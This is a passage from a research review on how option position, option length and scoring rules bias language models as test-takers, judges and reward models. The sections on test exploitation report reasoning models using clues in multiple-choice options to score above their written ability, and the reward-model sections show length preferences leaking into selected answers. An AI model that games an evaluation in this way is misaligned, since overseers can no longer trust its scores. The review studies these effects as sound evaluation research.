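These results contrast with those of Li and colleagues on exams, where step-by-step answers usually reduced the position effect. One possible reason is that an exam question has a correct answer that a model can reach by reasoning, whereas a choice between a safe portfolio and a riskier one with a higher return depends on taste, and a model can write a good argument for either. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a choice that position had already influenced. The four models are small, and one, Llama 3.1 8B, dates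 from 2024, so larger reasoning models might behave differently.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some support for the distinction between facts and taste. Reasoning models consistently favoured the last option, but changes of position affected them much less on factual questions than on questions about which response people preferred. The paper suggests that the models treat earlier text as steps in an argument and the last option as the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed a similar pattern, so this can't be specific to reasoning models. The explanation also does not fit the three small models that favoured the first portfolio more after reasoning.

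### Difficulty affects both length and bias

As the previous section described, order matters most when a model is unsure between its leading options. Hard questions cause this uncertainty and can also make the model reason for longer. Difficulty can therefore be a confounder, making reasoning length and position bias rise together even if the extra reasoning has no effect on the bias or reduces it.

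Buchanan and Foster's other results show how strong this common cause could be. They gave seven models three types of portfolio pairs, with each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which means position decided the choice. The models answered immediately, so differences in reasoning length could not affect the results.

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position |
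|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return and the other a lower risk | 14% |
| The model's own estimated preferences value them equally | 42% |

The zero is a count of 0 out of 1,260 comparisons. The equations above explain the pattern. If α is 1 and δ is 6, the log-odds of choosing A are 7 in one order and −5 in the other, so the model picks the same portfolio both times. If δ is only 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5, and the model picks A both times. The preference for the first position is equally strong in both cases, but it affects the choice only when the portfolios are close. (In practice α also varied somewhat from pair to pair.)

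Wang's partial correlations can remove the influence of difficulty only to the extent that the adjustment measures difficulty well. Accuracy, for example, is a coarse measure, because a model can be right with 99% confidence or with its top two options almost tied. Adjusting for how close the top two options are when the model answers without reasoning would be more convincing.

When difficulty causes position bias, the model is not necessarily guessing blindly. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models compare two plans for a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and one with a deliberately added flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the original about 66% of the time, but picked it in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases, according to another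 model that had been told what the flaw was. So it often identified the flaw in one order but failed to use that knowledge in the other. This evidence is limited because the two plans typically differ in about 2% of their text, so even a model that picked the original for its position would probably mention the difference in its explanation.

### Position can also change the length of the reasoning

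The position of an answer can affect how long a model reasons. Ebadian and colleagues compared reasoning length between the two orders, using only pairs that a model judged correctly in both. When the original plan came second, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence. The effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, the reasoning was longer with the original second even on pairs where the reported confidence stayed the same. Longer reasoning might lower a model's confidence, but that does not explain these cases.

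Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, describe a mechanism that might produce such an effect. They argue that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and that if its later reasoning contradicts the guess, it tends to recheck its work repeatedly, often to no purpose. They did not study option order. But if a model's first guess leaned towards A because of its position, and the reasoning then pointed to C, the conflict would make the reasoning longer. Position bias would then be a cause of longer reasoning, and the longest reasoning would occur on the questions where position most influenced the first guess.

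### What happens when researchers change the reasoning

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning gives better causal evidence than a correlation, because early and late cuts in the same reasoning share the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain a change between them. When Wang did this, position swayed 16% of answers after early cuts and 32% after late ones.

This argument holds only if the same questions contribute to every cut. If the cuts are at fixed numbers of tokens, a model that used 500 tokens on an easy question has nothing to cut at 4,000. The late cuts would then come only from questions with long reasoning, which are likely to be harder, so difficulty would again explain part of the rise. One solution is to follow each answer separately. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice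 question at later and later points, and measures how the probability of each letter changes.

Even if position bias clearly rose when the same answers were cut off later, the experiment would show how bias builds up in the text, not that allowing more reasoning gives users more biased answers. If a model leans towards A in its opening lines and then collects arguments for A, a later cut leaves more of those arguments in place. A model that answers without reasoning might have been just as biased.

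*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning more directly, by varying the models' reasoning effort. At each setting, models graded texts by choosing from a list of five scores, whose order was counterbalanced so that an unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time. The paper measures the departure from an even spread with a chi-squared statistic, for which values above 9.49 are significant.

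For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the position bias statistic on a set of graded stories was 151 at low reasoning effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. On a scale from 0 to 1 that does not depend on the number of gradings, these are about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.05. The bias fell from low to medium effort but did not fall further at high effort, and it was significant at every setting. These results come from one model and one set of texts, and Xu and colleagues found that the effect of effort differed between models.

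The researchers also tried different prompts on six models. Asking the models to check the text step by step reduced the average strength of their position preference by only 8%, and telling them to ignore the order of the scores reduced it by 1%. Giving them two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. Clarifying what the scores mean therefore helped more than asking for more reasoning, which fits the view that position matters most when a model is unsure how to choose.

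### Comparisons with other biases

The studies in the rest of this section do not measure position bias. They are still useful because some of them use formats other than multiple choice, and because they show how easily reasoning length can mislead.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, as a single number. The prompt described a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so about half of an unbiased model's estimates should favour the good cause. The bias measure is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favour the good cause, so it is 0 for an unbiased model and 1 for a model whose estimates always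 favour that cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored around 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause.

Betley and colleagues divided each model's answers into five groups by reasoning length. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, the opposite of Wang's result for position. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of the bad cause. At its maximum effort setting, Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side 92% of the time when its first estimate was on that side, and 48% of the time when its first estimate was on the bad side. Much of the correlation could therefore arise because first estimates on the bad side led both to longer reasoning and to less measured bias in the final answer.

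Other comparisons in the same experiment gave mixed results. In every model, the last estimate in the reasoning was more biased than the first. Yet higher effort settings led to less biased final answers, both in this experiment and in a task where models had to choose at random between leisure activities. The effort result is the most useful for someone choosing a setting, because the researchers changed the effort themselves. Together, the two findings also show that Wang's truncation experiment and the results of Li and colleagues need not conflict, because a bias can grow during a piece of reasoning while models that reason more end up less biased on average.

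*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found no such benefit from more reasoning. It tested seven models on 30 short decision scenarios covering six biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. The models answered on a numbered scale rather than in free-form writing, but the bias came from the wording, not the order of the options. The biases did not reliably shrink with longer reasoning in any model. Reasoning models were more biased than comparable models without reasoning by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

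Its token counts also show that a reasoning budget can be a poor measure of how much a model reasons. When the requested ceiling rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose from 437 tokens to 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 ignored the limit and exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls. Raising the ceiling above the lowest setting therefore barely changed how much three of the four reasoning models reasoned. The results also provide little evidence about much longer reasoning, since no scenario averaged more than about 3,400 tokens. A test of position bias that reports only the requested budget would not show how much the models actually reasoned.

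Research on social bias, such as the use of stereotypes, suggests that how long a model reasons matters less than how it reasons. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that wrong answers followed longer reasoning than correct ones on average, but the correlations between length and correctness were weak (−0.15 to −0.23). In *BiasTrace* (2026), reasoning that showed signs of overthinking averaged 885 tokens, against 378 for the rest, and overthinking still predicted biased answers after adjusting for length.

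*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) proposes a mechanism that could also apply to position. It compares a model's predictions on pairs of matched inputs and finds that thinking makes the model more confident in whichever answer it is already leaning towards. This shrinks the difference between the two predictions when the model leans towards the same answer on both inputs, and widens it when the model leans towards opposite answers. For position, the matched inputs would be two orders of the same options. On an easy question, the model would lean towards the correct option in both orders, and thinking would remove the effect of order. On a hard one, it might lean towards whichever option is labelled A in each order, and thinking would make it more confident in both answers. Position bias would then fall on average but persist in the longest reasoning, as Li and colleagues and Wang found.

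## Do models prefer longer answers, in tests and in written responses?

Making one option in a multiple-choice question longer can change a model's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points, even if the added words are irrelevant to the question. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options in two exams without hinting at the answer. They then lengthened either only the right option or only one wrong option. The table gives each model's original accuracy on MMLU in per cent and the change in percentage points after each kind of lengthening.

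| | Original accuracy | Change with right option longer | Change with one wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | +28.7 | −24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | +16.4 | −18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | +8.7 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | +20.1 | −11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | +14.8 | −8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | +10.7 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | +4.5 | −1.9 |

GPT-4o's accuracy changed the least. A ceiling effect does not explain this, because Qwen2.5 72B started from almost the same accuracy but lost 9.8 points when one wrong option was made longer, while GPT-4o lost 1.9. On the other exam, which uses school science questions, most models started at 90% or more and changed less.

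The gains from lengthening the right option may come partly from hints in the added text. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rewrote the options, and the remark about fashion and food in the Paris example suits France better than most countries. Human reviewers checked 100 rewritten questions and found a problem in only one, but they may have missed associations this weak. The losses from lengthening a wrong option are better evidence of length bias, since a hint towards the right answer would not cause them.

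When Zhao and colleagues lengthened one wrong option, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 53.6%, but when they lengthened all three, it was 64.8%. Accuracy was also higher with three long wrong options than with one in the other two models tested this way. A simple preference for long options can't explain this. If it favoured every long option by the same amount, lengthening two more wrong options would make them more likely to be chosen, so accuracy could not rise. Perhaps models favour an option whose length stands out, which in this case was the short, correct one.

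### Long options about pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures did not recover in this way. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* tested ten models on 5,976 questions about photos of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. GPT-4o wrote a short version of the options, which described two or three visible features, and a more detailed version about twice as long. The table shows percentage accuracy on bird photos when the options did not name the species.

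| | All short | Right short, wrong long | All long | Right long, wrong short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 45.2 | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 66.0 | 44.3 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 65.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.2 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.0 | 26.6 | 64.9 | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 31.2 | 8.9 | 26.7 | 96.8 |

In the paper's baseline, all the options are long, so shortening the right one also removes details that would help a model recognise the bird. The first two columns make a cleaner comparison, because the right option is short in both and only the wrong ones change. Lengthening the wrong options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 18 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by about 34. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy did not fall on birds, but it fell from 69.2% to 57.5% on dogs.

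Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. Similar species share many features, so a long description of the wrong bird may contain more details that match the photo than a short description of the right one. A model that picks the description with the most matching details would then choose the wrong bird, even if length itself had no effect on its choice.

The effect grew when the models had less information, as position effects do. Naming the species in the options reduced GPT-4o's loss from 18 points to 6. Blurring the photos widened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap between long and short correct options from 67 points to 72.

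The preference for long options disappeared when the model assessed each option separately. In another test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes-or-no question about each option and counted the one with the highest probability of "yes" as its answer. On bird photos without species names, its accuracy was 62.8% when the right option was the short one and 45.7% when it was the long one, a reversal of the earlier preference. With species names, the two figures were 69.1% and 70.4%. The reversal may have occurred because a longer description contains more details that could fail to match the photo.

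### When the scoring rule creates the bias

The models in these two studies chose among lettered options. As *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains, the lettered format scores only the letters, so the length of an option's text does not enter the score. Other tests, especially of models that have not yet learned to follow instructions, calculate the probability of each option's full text and count the most probable option as the answer. For an answer a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and a question x, the score is

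log P(a | x) = Σ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

When an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, long answers tend to lose, because log probabilities are never positive and extra tokens can't raise the sum. A common fix is to divide the sum by the answer's length. Some evaluators count length in tokens, but EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes a version that counts bytes, so the result doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

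Suppose a test has two questions, "Which country's capital is Kinshasa?" and "Which country's capital is Libreville?", each with the options "Gabon" and "Democratic Republic of the Congo". For simplicity, each word is one token. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Question and option | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Sum divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinshasa: Gabon | 0.04 | −3.22 | −3.22 |
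| Kinshasa: Democratic Republic of the Congo (right) | 0.05, then 0.9 four times | −3.42 | −0.68 |
| Libreville: Gabon (right) | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Libreville: Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.1, then 0.95 four times | −2.51 | −0.50 |

On the Kinshasa question, the sum wrongly picks Gabon. The model might have given "DR Congo" a higher probability, so the full name starts with a low one, and its four further tokens push it below Gabon. Dividing by length gives the right answer. On the Libreville question, the sum picks the right answer, but dividing by length picks the wrong one. The tokens after "Democratic" are almost certain, so they raise the average although they contain no evidence about Libreville. Dividing by bytes gives the same two choices as dividing by tokens.

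Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and creates a bias towards long answers. Oostermeijer proposes Bayesian accuracy, which calculates the posterior probability of each answer under an explicit prior over answer length, an assumption about how likely each length is before considering the content. This method removes any effect of length that grows by a fixed amount per token. Across several benchmarks, it showed less length bias than either older rule, without extra runs of the model.

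A simplified version of the idea gets both example questions right. Suppose each extra token typically multiplies an answer's probability by 0.7, whatever its content, and that both lengths are equally likely to be correct. Undoing this penalty adds −log 0.7, or about 0.36, to an answer's score for each extra token, for a total of 1.43 for the longer name. The longer name then scores −1.99 on the Kinshasa question, ahead of Gabon's −3.22, and −1.08 on the Libreville question, behind Gabon's −0.69. The posterior probabilities of the right answers are 77% and 60%, respectively.

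Properties of the options other than length can also distort these scores. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that superficial features of the options affect both the raw and the length-normalised scores, and proposes a score based on how much the question shifts each option's probability. A reported length bias is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule, because the same model can seem to favour short answers under one rule and long answers under another.

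### Reward models

To test reward models, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be wordier, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

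| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for wordiness rather than an ability to check maths. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was wordy. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers over-corrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for long answers. Rating wordy solutions lower may be partly justified, though, because an 8-billion-parameter model that lengthens a short solution to 477 words may also make it less clear.

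The newer models penalise padded maths solutions, but they do not favour short answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts with better and worse responses, all five models tended to give higher rewards to longer responses. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer four and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations do not show a bias on their own, because they mix different prompts, some of which need longer answers.

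### How a reward model's preference could reach a model's writing

Best-of-N selection is one way a length bias can enter written responses. A model writes N answers to the same prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If reward and length correlate among those answers, the chosen answer will tend to be longer than average when the correlation is positive and shorter when it is negative. With 64 answers, if reward and length follow a joint normal distribution, the expected difference is about 2.3ρ standard deviations of length, where ρ is the correlation.

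Fein and colleagues measured this correlation on 64 solutions that Llama 3.2 1B had written for each of 807 maths problems. It was 0.30 for DeBERTa, so the formula predicts that DeBERTa's chosen solution would be about 0.7 standard deviations longer than average. For the newer models it was between −0.02 and 0.03, which predicts almost no difference. These models therefore barely penalised length in solutions written without any request for wordiness, although they had penalised the 477-word rewrites. On more varied instructions, the correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the others.

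The researchers then removed from each reward model's internal activations the direction that best separated long answers from short ones. On the maths problems, this reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the only model with a strong length bias, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points, so length bias measurably reduced accuracy only in DeBERTa.

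They also tested an existing correction that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts at once. On the varied instructions, it reduced the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation was 0.12, slightly above the 0.10 without correction. Like dividing log-probabilities by length, an adjustment can work on average but fail among the answers to a single prompt, which are the ones being compared.

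Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect than best-of-N selection, which only chooses among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and then samples new ones from the changed model, so even a weak preference for length could build up over many rounds. A best-of-64 test can't show this buildup.

### Model judges

Two studies that tested five of the same judges reached very different conclusions about length. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was padded, and scored each judge by subtracting the share of pairs in which it chose the shorter answer from the share in which it chose the longer one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a standard benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

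| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

None of the judges in the larger study, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had a correlation above 0.011. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is now small, at least with the one set of judging instructions they used.

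Part of the disagreement may come from which pairs of answers are compared. When two answers differ in quality, a judge can choose based on quality. The answers in a padded pair have the same content, so a judge that doesn't declare a tie has little besides length to base its choice on. A judge could therefore strongly prefer padding in these pairs even if length rarely decides ordinary comparisons.

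However, the correlations are smaller than this explanation predicts. Better answers are often more complete and therefore longer, so even a judge without length bias should show some positive correlation. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction. The judges may have penalized padding enough to offset their preference for complete answers, or using both orders of each pair in the calculation may have hidden the relationship. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the judges ignore length.

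Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges tended to prefer longer summaries. Before they controlled length, the winning summary was on average 13 to 14 words longer than the losing one, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. The correlation was statistically clear for all four judges, including GPT-4o mini, for which Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.010. When every summary had a budget of 10% of the article's length, the average difference fell to about one word and the correlation to 0.16. Judges are unlikely to respond to a single extra word, so the remaining correlation probably reflects content.

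If long answers tend to have more formatting, a judge that prefers formatting will also seem to prefer length. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly favoured the Markdown version, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who judged a sample of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

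The measurements for individual judges are also imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. If it seldom declared a tie, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Llama's score of +0.44 means it chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, which would almost never happen by chance.

### The length of models' own answers

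Models often write more than a question needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. These were factual questions, requests for one line of code, and unclear messages such as "help", to which a model should reply with a brief question. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. The excess length is

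max(0, L − B),

where L is the number of characters in the model's answer and B the number in the short one. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the short answer is "Canberra", with 8 characters. A model that writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." uses 37, an excess of 29. The median excess differed by a factor of about ten between models. Some filled the gap when a message was unclear, and others surrounded a single line of code with explanations.

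This test shows that models write too much on simple prompts, but not why. Training on rewards that favour length is one possible cause. Uncertainty is another. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used more words when they were less sure of the answer. The formula counts an answer that is too short as zero, so it can't detect a model that has learned to be too brief. The test also doesn't show whether the models that write the most favour long answers when they judge.

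### Option-length bias and verbosity bias in the same model

No study appears to have measured both option-length bias and verbosity bias in the same model with the same questions and answers. The closest evidence comes from models that appear in separate studies of the two biases, and it is mixed.

GPT-4o scored 1.9 points lower on MMLU when one wrong option was lengthened, and about 18 points lower on the bird photos when all the wrong options were lengthened. When it judged 50 pairs of padded and shorter answers, it chose the longer version only two fewer times than the shorter one. This suggests a model can have an option-length bias without a verbosity bias. But GPT-4o could declare a tie as a judge and had to pick an option in the tests, so the different rules may explain the different results.

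By contrast, GPT-4o mini lost 5.9 points on MMLU when one wrong option was made longer, and it also favoured the longer text when judging summaries. However, the longer summaries may have been more informative, so this preference does not establish a verbosity bias.

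## What happens to position bias when the answer options are removed?

Without answer options, a model can't favor an option because of its position, but accuracy also falls, often by 30 points or more on the same questions. That drop is weak evidence about position bias, because options help a model in several ways that don't depend on their order.

### The same questions with and without options

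Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats on 15 benchmarks with 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. They dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following", and graded the written answers with a program instead of a model judge. The table shows their main conditions.

| Condition | What the model sees | How it answers |
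|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | Reasons, then writes an answer |
| Question and options | Both from the start | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Options only | The options without the question | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Options afterwards | The question, and the options once it has reasoned | Picks a letter at once |

They call their measure exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k,

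where A_MC is the accuracy with the question and options, A_FT the accuracy with the question only, and k the number of options. E is the gap that remains after crediting the model with random guesses on every question it got wrong in writing. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without. Guessing would win a quarter of the missing 40%, which raises the 60% to 70%, so E is 20 points.

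Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. After correction for guessing, nearly every model still had an advantage (E), and reasoning models generally had the largest. A high score without options limits how large E can be. For example, o3 scored 77.3% without options, so its E could not exceed 17 points. When models without built-in reasoning saw the options only after they had reasoned, their multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of their written performance.

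The drop also appears in 2026 models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 medical exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without, and each model lost about 24 to 40 points. If the models guessed at random among four options on the questions they missed without options, their average would rise from 50.9% to about 63%, so guessing could account for 12 of the 31 points. Some of the rest may come from the questions, because Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter out those that depend on their options. For example, a question about the best next treatment can have several defensible answers until the options narrow it down.

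### Why the gap is not a position effect

Answer options can contain clues to the correct answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models the options without the questions. All the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of school science questions. The models' written reasoning mentioned ruling out false statements, recalling facts, spotting patterns and guessing the hidden question. When a model tried to guess the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time.

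In one of the researchers' examples, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked which of them could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle. It had used a clue in the options that would have worked in any order.

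A model can also work out an answer and pick the closest option. Raman and colleagues found that this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. They also found a preference for "none of the above" that did not depend on its position. When reasoning models saw only the options, in random order, they picked it 56% of the time, although it was right 25% of the time. The models' reasoning suggests that they treated the question as a trick.

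An unbiased model could use all of these clues and still choose the same option in every order, so researchers have to reorder the options to find a position effect. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) did this and also compared formats in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash questions about videos from six benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini graded the written answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

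| Benchmark | With options | Options shuffled | Digits instead of letters | No options, Claude judging | No options, GPT judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 63.8 | 56.0 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
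| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 |

Removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 58 points, while shuffling or relabelling them never changed it by more than 1.3 points. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the small changes, because these scores lie in the range where Tamba could detect position bias. But as with Ku's LSAT results, individual answers may have changed more than the averages did.

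The size of the gap also depends on how the answers are graded. On EgoSchema, both judges gave the written answers an average of 58 points out of 100, but fewer than a third of the answers reached the 80 points needed to count as correct. The model scored higher on this benchmark with the options and no video (47.6%) than with the video and no options. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports that options raised the accuracy of two Qwen models by 25 to 60 points. Its two judges agreed on 96.6% of answers, so disagreement between judges is not a problem in every test.

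Piercy and colleagues also tested when the options help. They had three agents search the videos without seeing any options, saved each agent's record, and revealed the options only for the final answer. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy came within 3.4 points of the usual multiple-choice score. Most of the benefit of seeing the options therefore comes when the agent picks its answer rather than during the search. In this setup, the order of the options could affect only that last step.

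Instead of removing the options, a test can keep them but make them less helpful. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) does this by having several questions share one pool of options, which makes guessing and elimination harder. When three questions from a video benchmark shared 12 options, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.8%. Harder elimination may not be the only cause, since a longer list could also increase the effect of position.

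### Written answers with the options still in view

Some of the position bias in older studies comes from how researchers read off the answer. A common shortcut is to take whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of the reply. But the model might start its reply with "The" or "Based on" and then name a different option. *My Answer is C* (2024) showed that, for models trained to follow instructions, the letter chosen by this shortcut does not reliably match the written answer.

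*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the robustness of the model's written answer with that of its most probable letter. Where the two differed, the written answer was less sensitive to changes in the question. When they differed on more than half of the questions, the written answer was also less sensitive to the order of the options, even after PriDe had corrected the letter probabilities. Ok and colleagues also used the most probable letter to measure position effects in 41 open models, so their results may overstate the effects users would see in written replies. But these tests kept the options in the prompt, so they show how the form of the reply affects position bias, not what happens when the options are removed.

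A model can also write the right answer and then pick the wrong letter. Raman and colleagues counted how often this happened in the options-afterwards condition and reported rates from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. A preference for certain letters could cause some of these errors, but the paper doesn't break them down by letter.

A model's wrong choices are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it actually made. A model that picks A when it is unsure may not believe what option A states.

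### Where models put the right answer in questions they write

Models that write exam questions put the correct answer at some letters more often than others, as the first section described. Tang and colleagues measured this bias by adding up how far each letter's share of the correct answers is from 25%. Half of that sum is the share of answers that would have to move to another letter for all four letters to be equally common. On school subjects, that share was 33% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 12% for Mistral 7B, the least biased of the ten language models.

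They also tested whether a model chooses the correct answer's position before it writes the options. They trained a small classifier to predict the letter of the correct answer from the model's internal activations during the question. In every model they tested, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. In Llama 3.2 3B, they then pushed the activations in the direction that distinguishes questions with answer B from those with answer A. This moved up to 22% of the correct answers from A to B, compared with 8% to 10% for strong pushes in random directions. However, the direction does not represent position alone, because the push sometimes changed the question too. For example, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent.

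Asking the models to spread their answers evenly made the answers more balanced. The bias nearly disappeared in DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 3 Pro on some tasks, but smaller models still had trouble balancing their answers.

This is a real bias of output position, but it differs from option-position bias, which can make a model choose a wrong answer. A model writing a question can identify the correct answer and still put it at B too often. The preferred letters do not match well either. The models that Li and colleagues tested, mainly from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, generally did best in exams when the correct option was at A, but models from these families tend to put the correct answer at B when they write questions. A general preference for one letter would not produce both results, although the two studies used different versions of some models and different questions.

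The two biases can still combine in practice. If a developer builds a test from model-written questions in which B is correct too often, and doesn't shuffle the options, a model that favours B when unsure will score higher than it should.

### The first step and the last number

Free-form answers still have a beginning and an end, though most don't contain four options in a row. Two studies of written reasoning appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether the beginning or the end matters more.

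In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two reasoning models solve 60 problems from AIME, a US maths competition, 64 times each. They defined the first step of the reasoning as everything before the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They stopped each model after that step, made it answer, and compared this answer with the one it gave after its full reasoning.

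In DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B, final accuracy was 40 points lower on average when the early answer was wrong. Hard questions could cause both the early and final errors, but the difference was still 33 points among the questions the model solved most often. The correlation between a correct early answer and a correct final answer was 0.60.

A second experiment gives causal evidence. The researchers took the closing summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and inserted the rest as the first step of a new attempt. In another version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The table shows the models' final accuracy.

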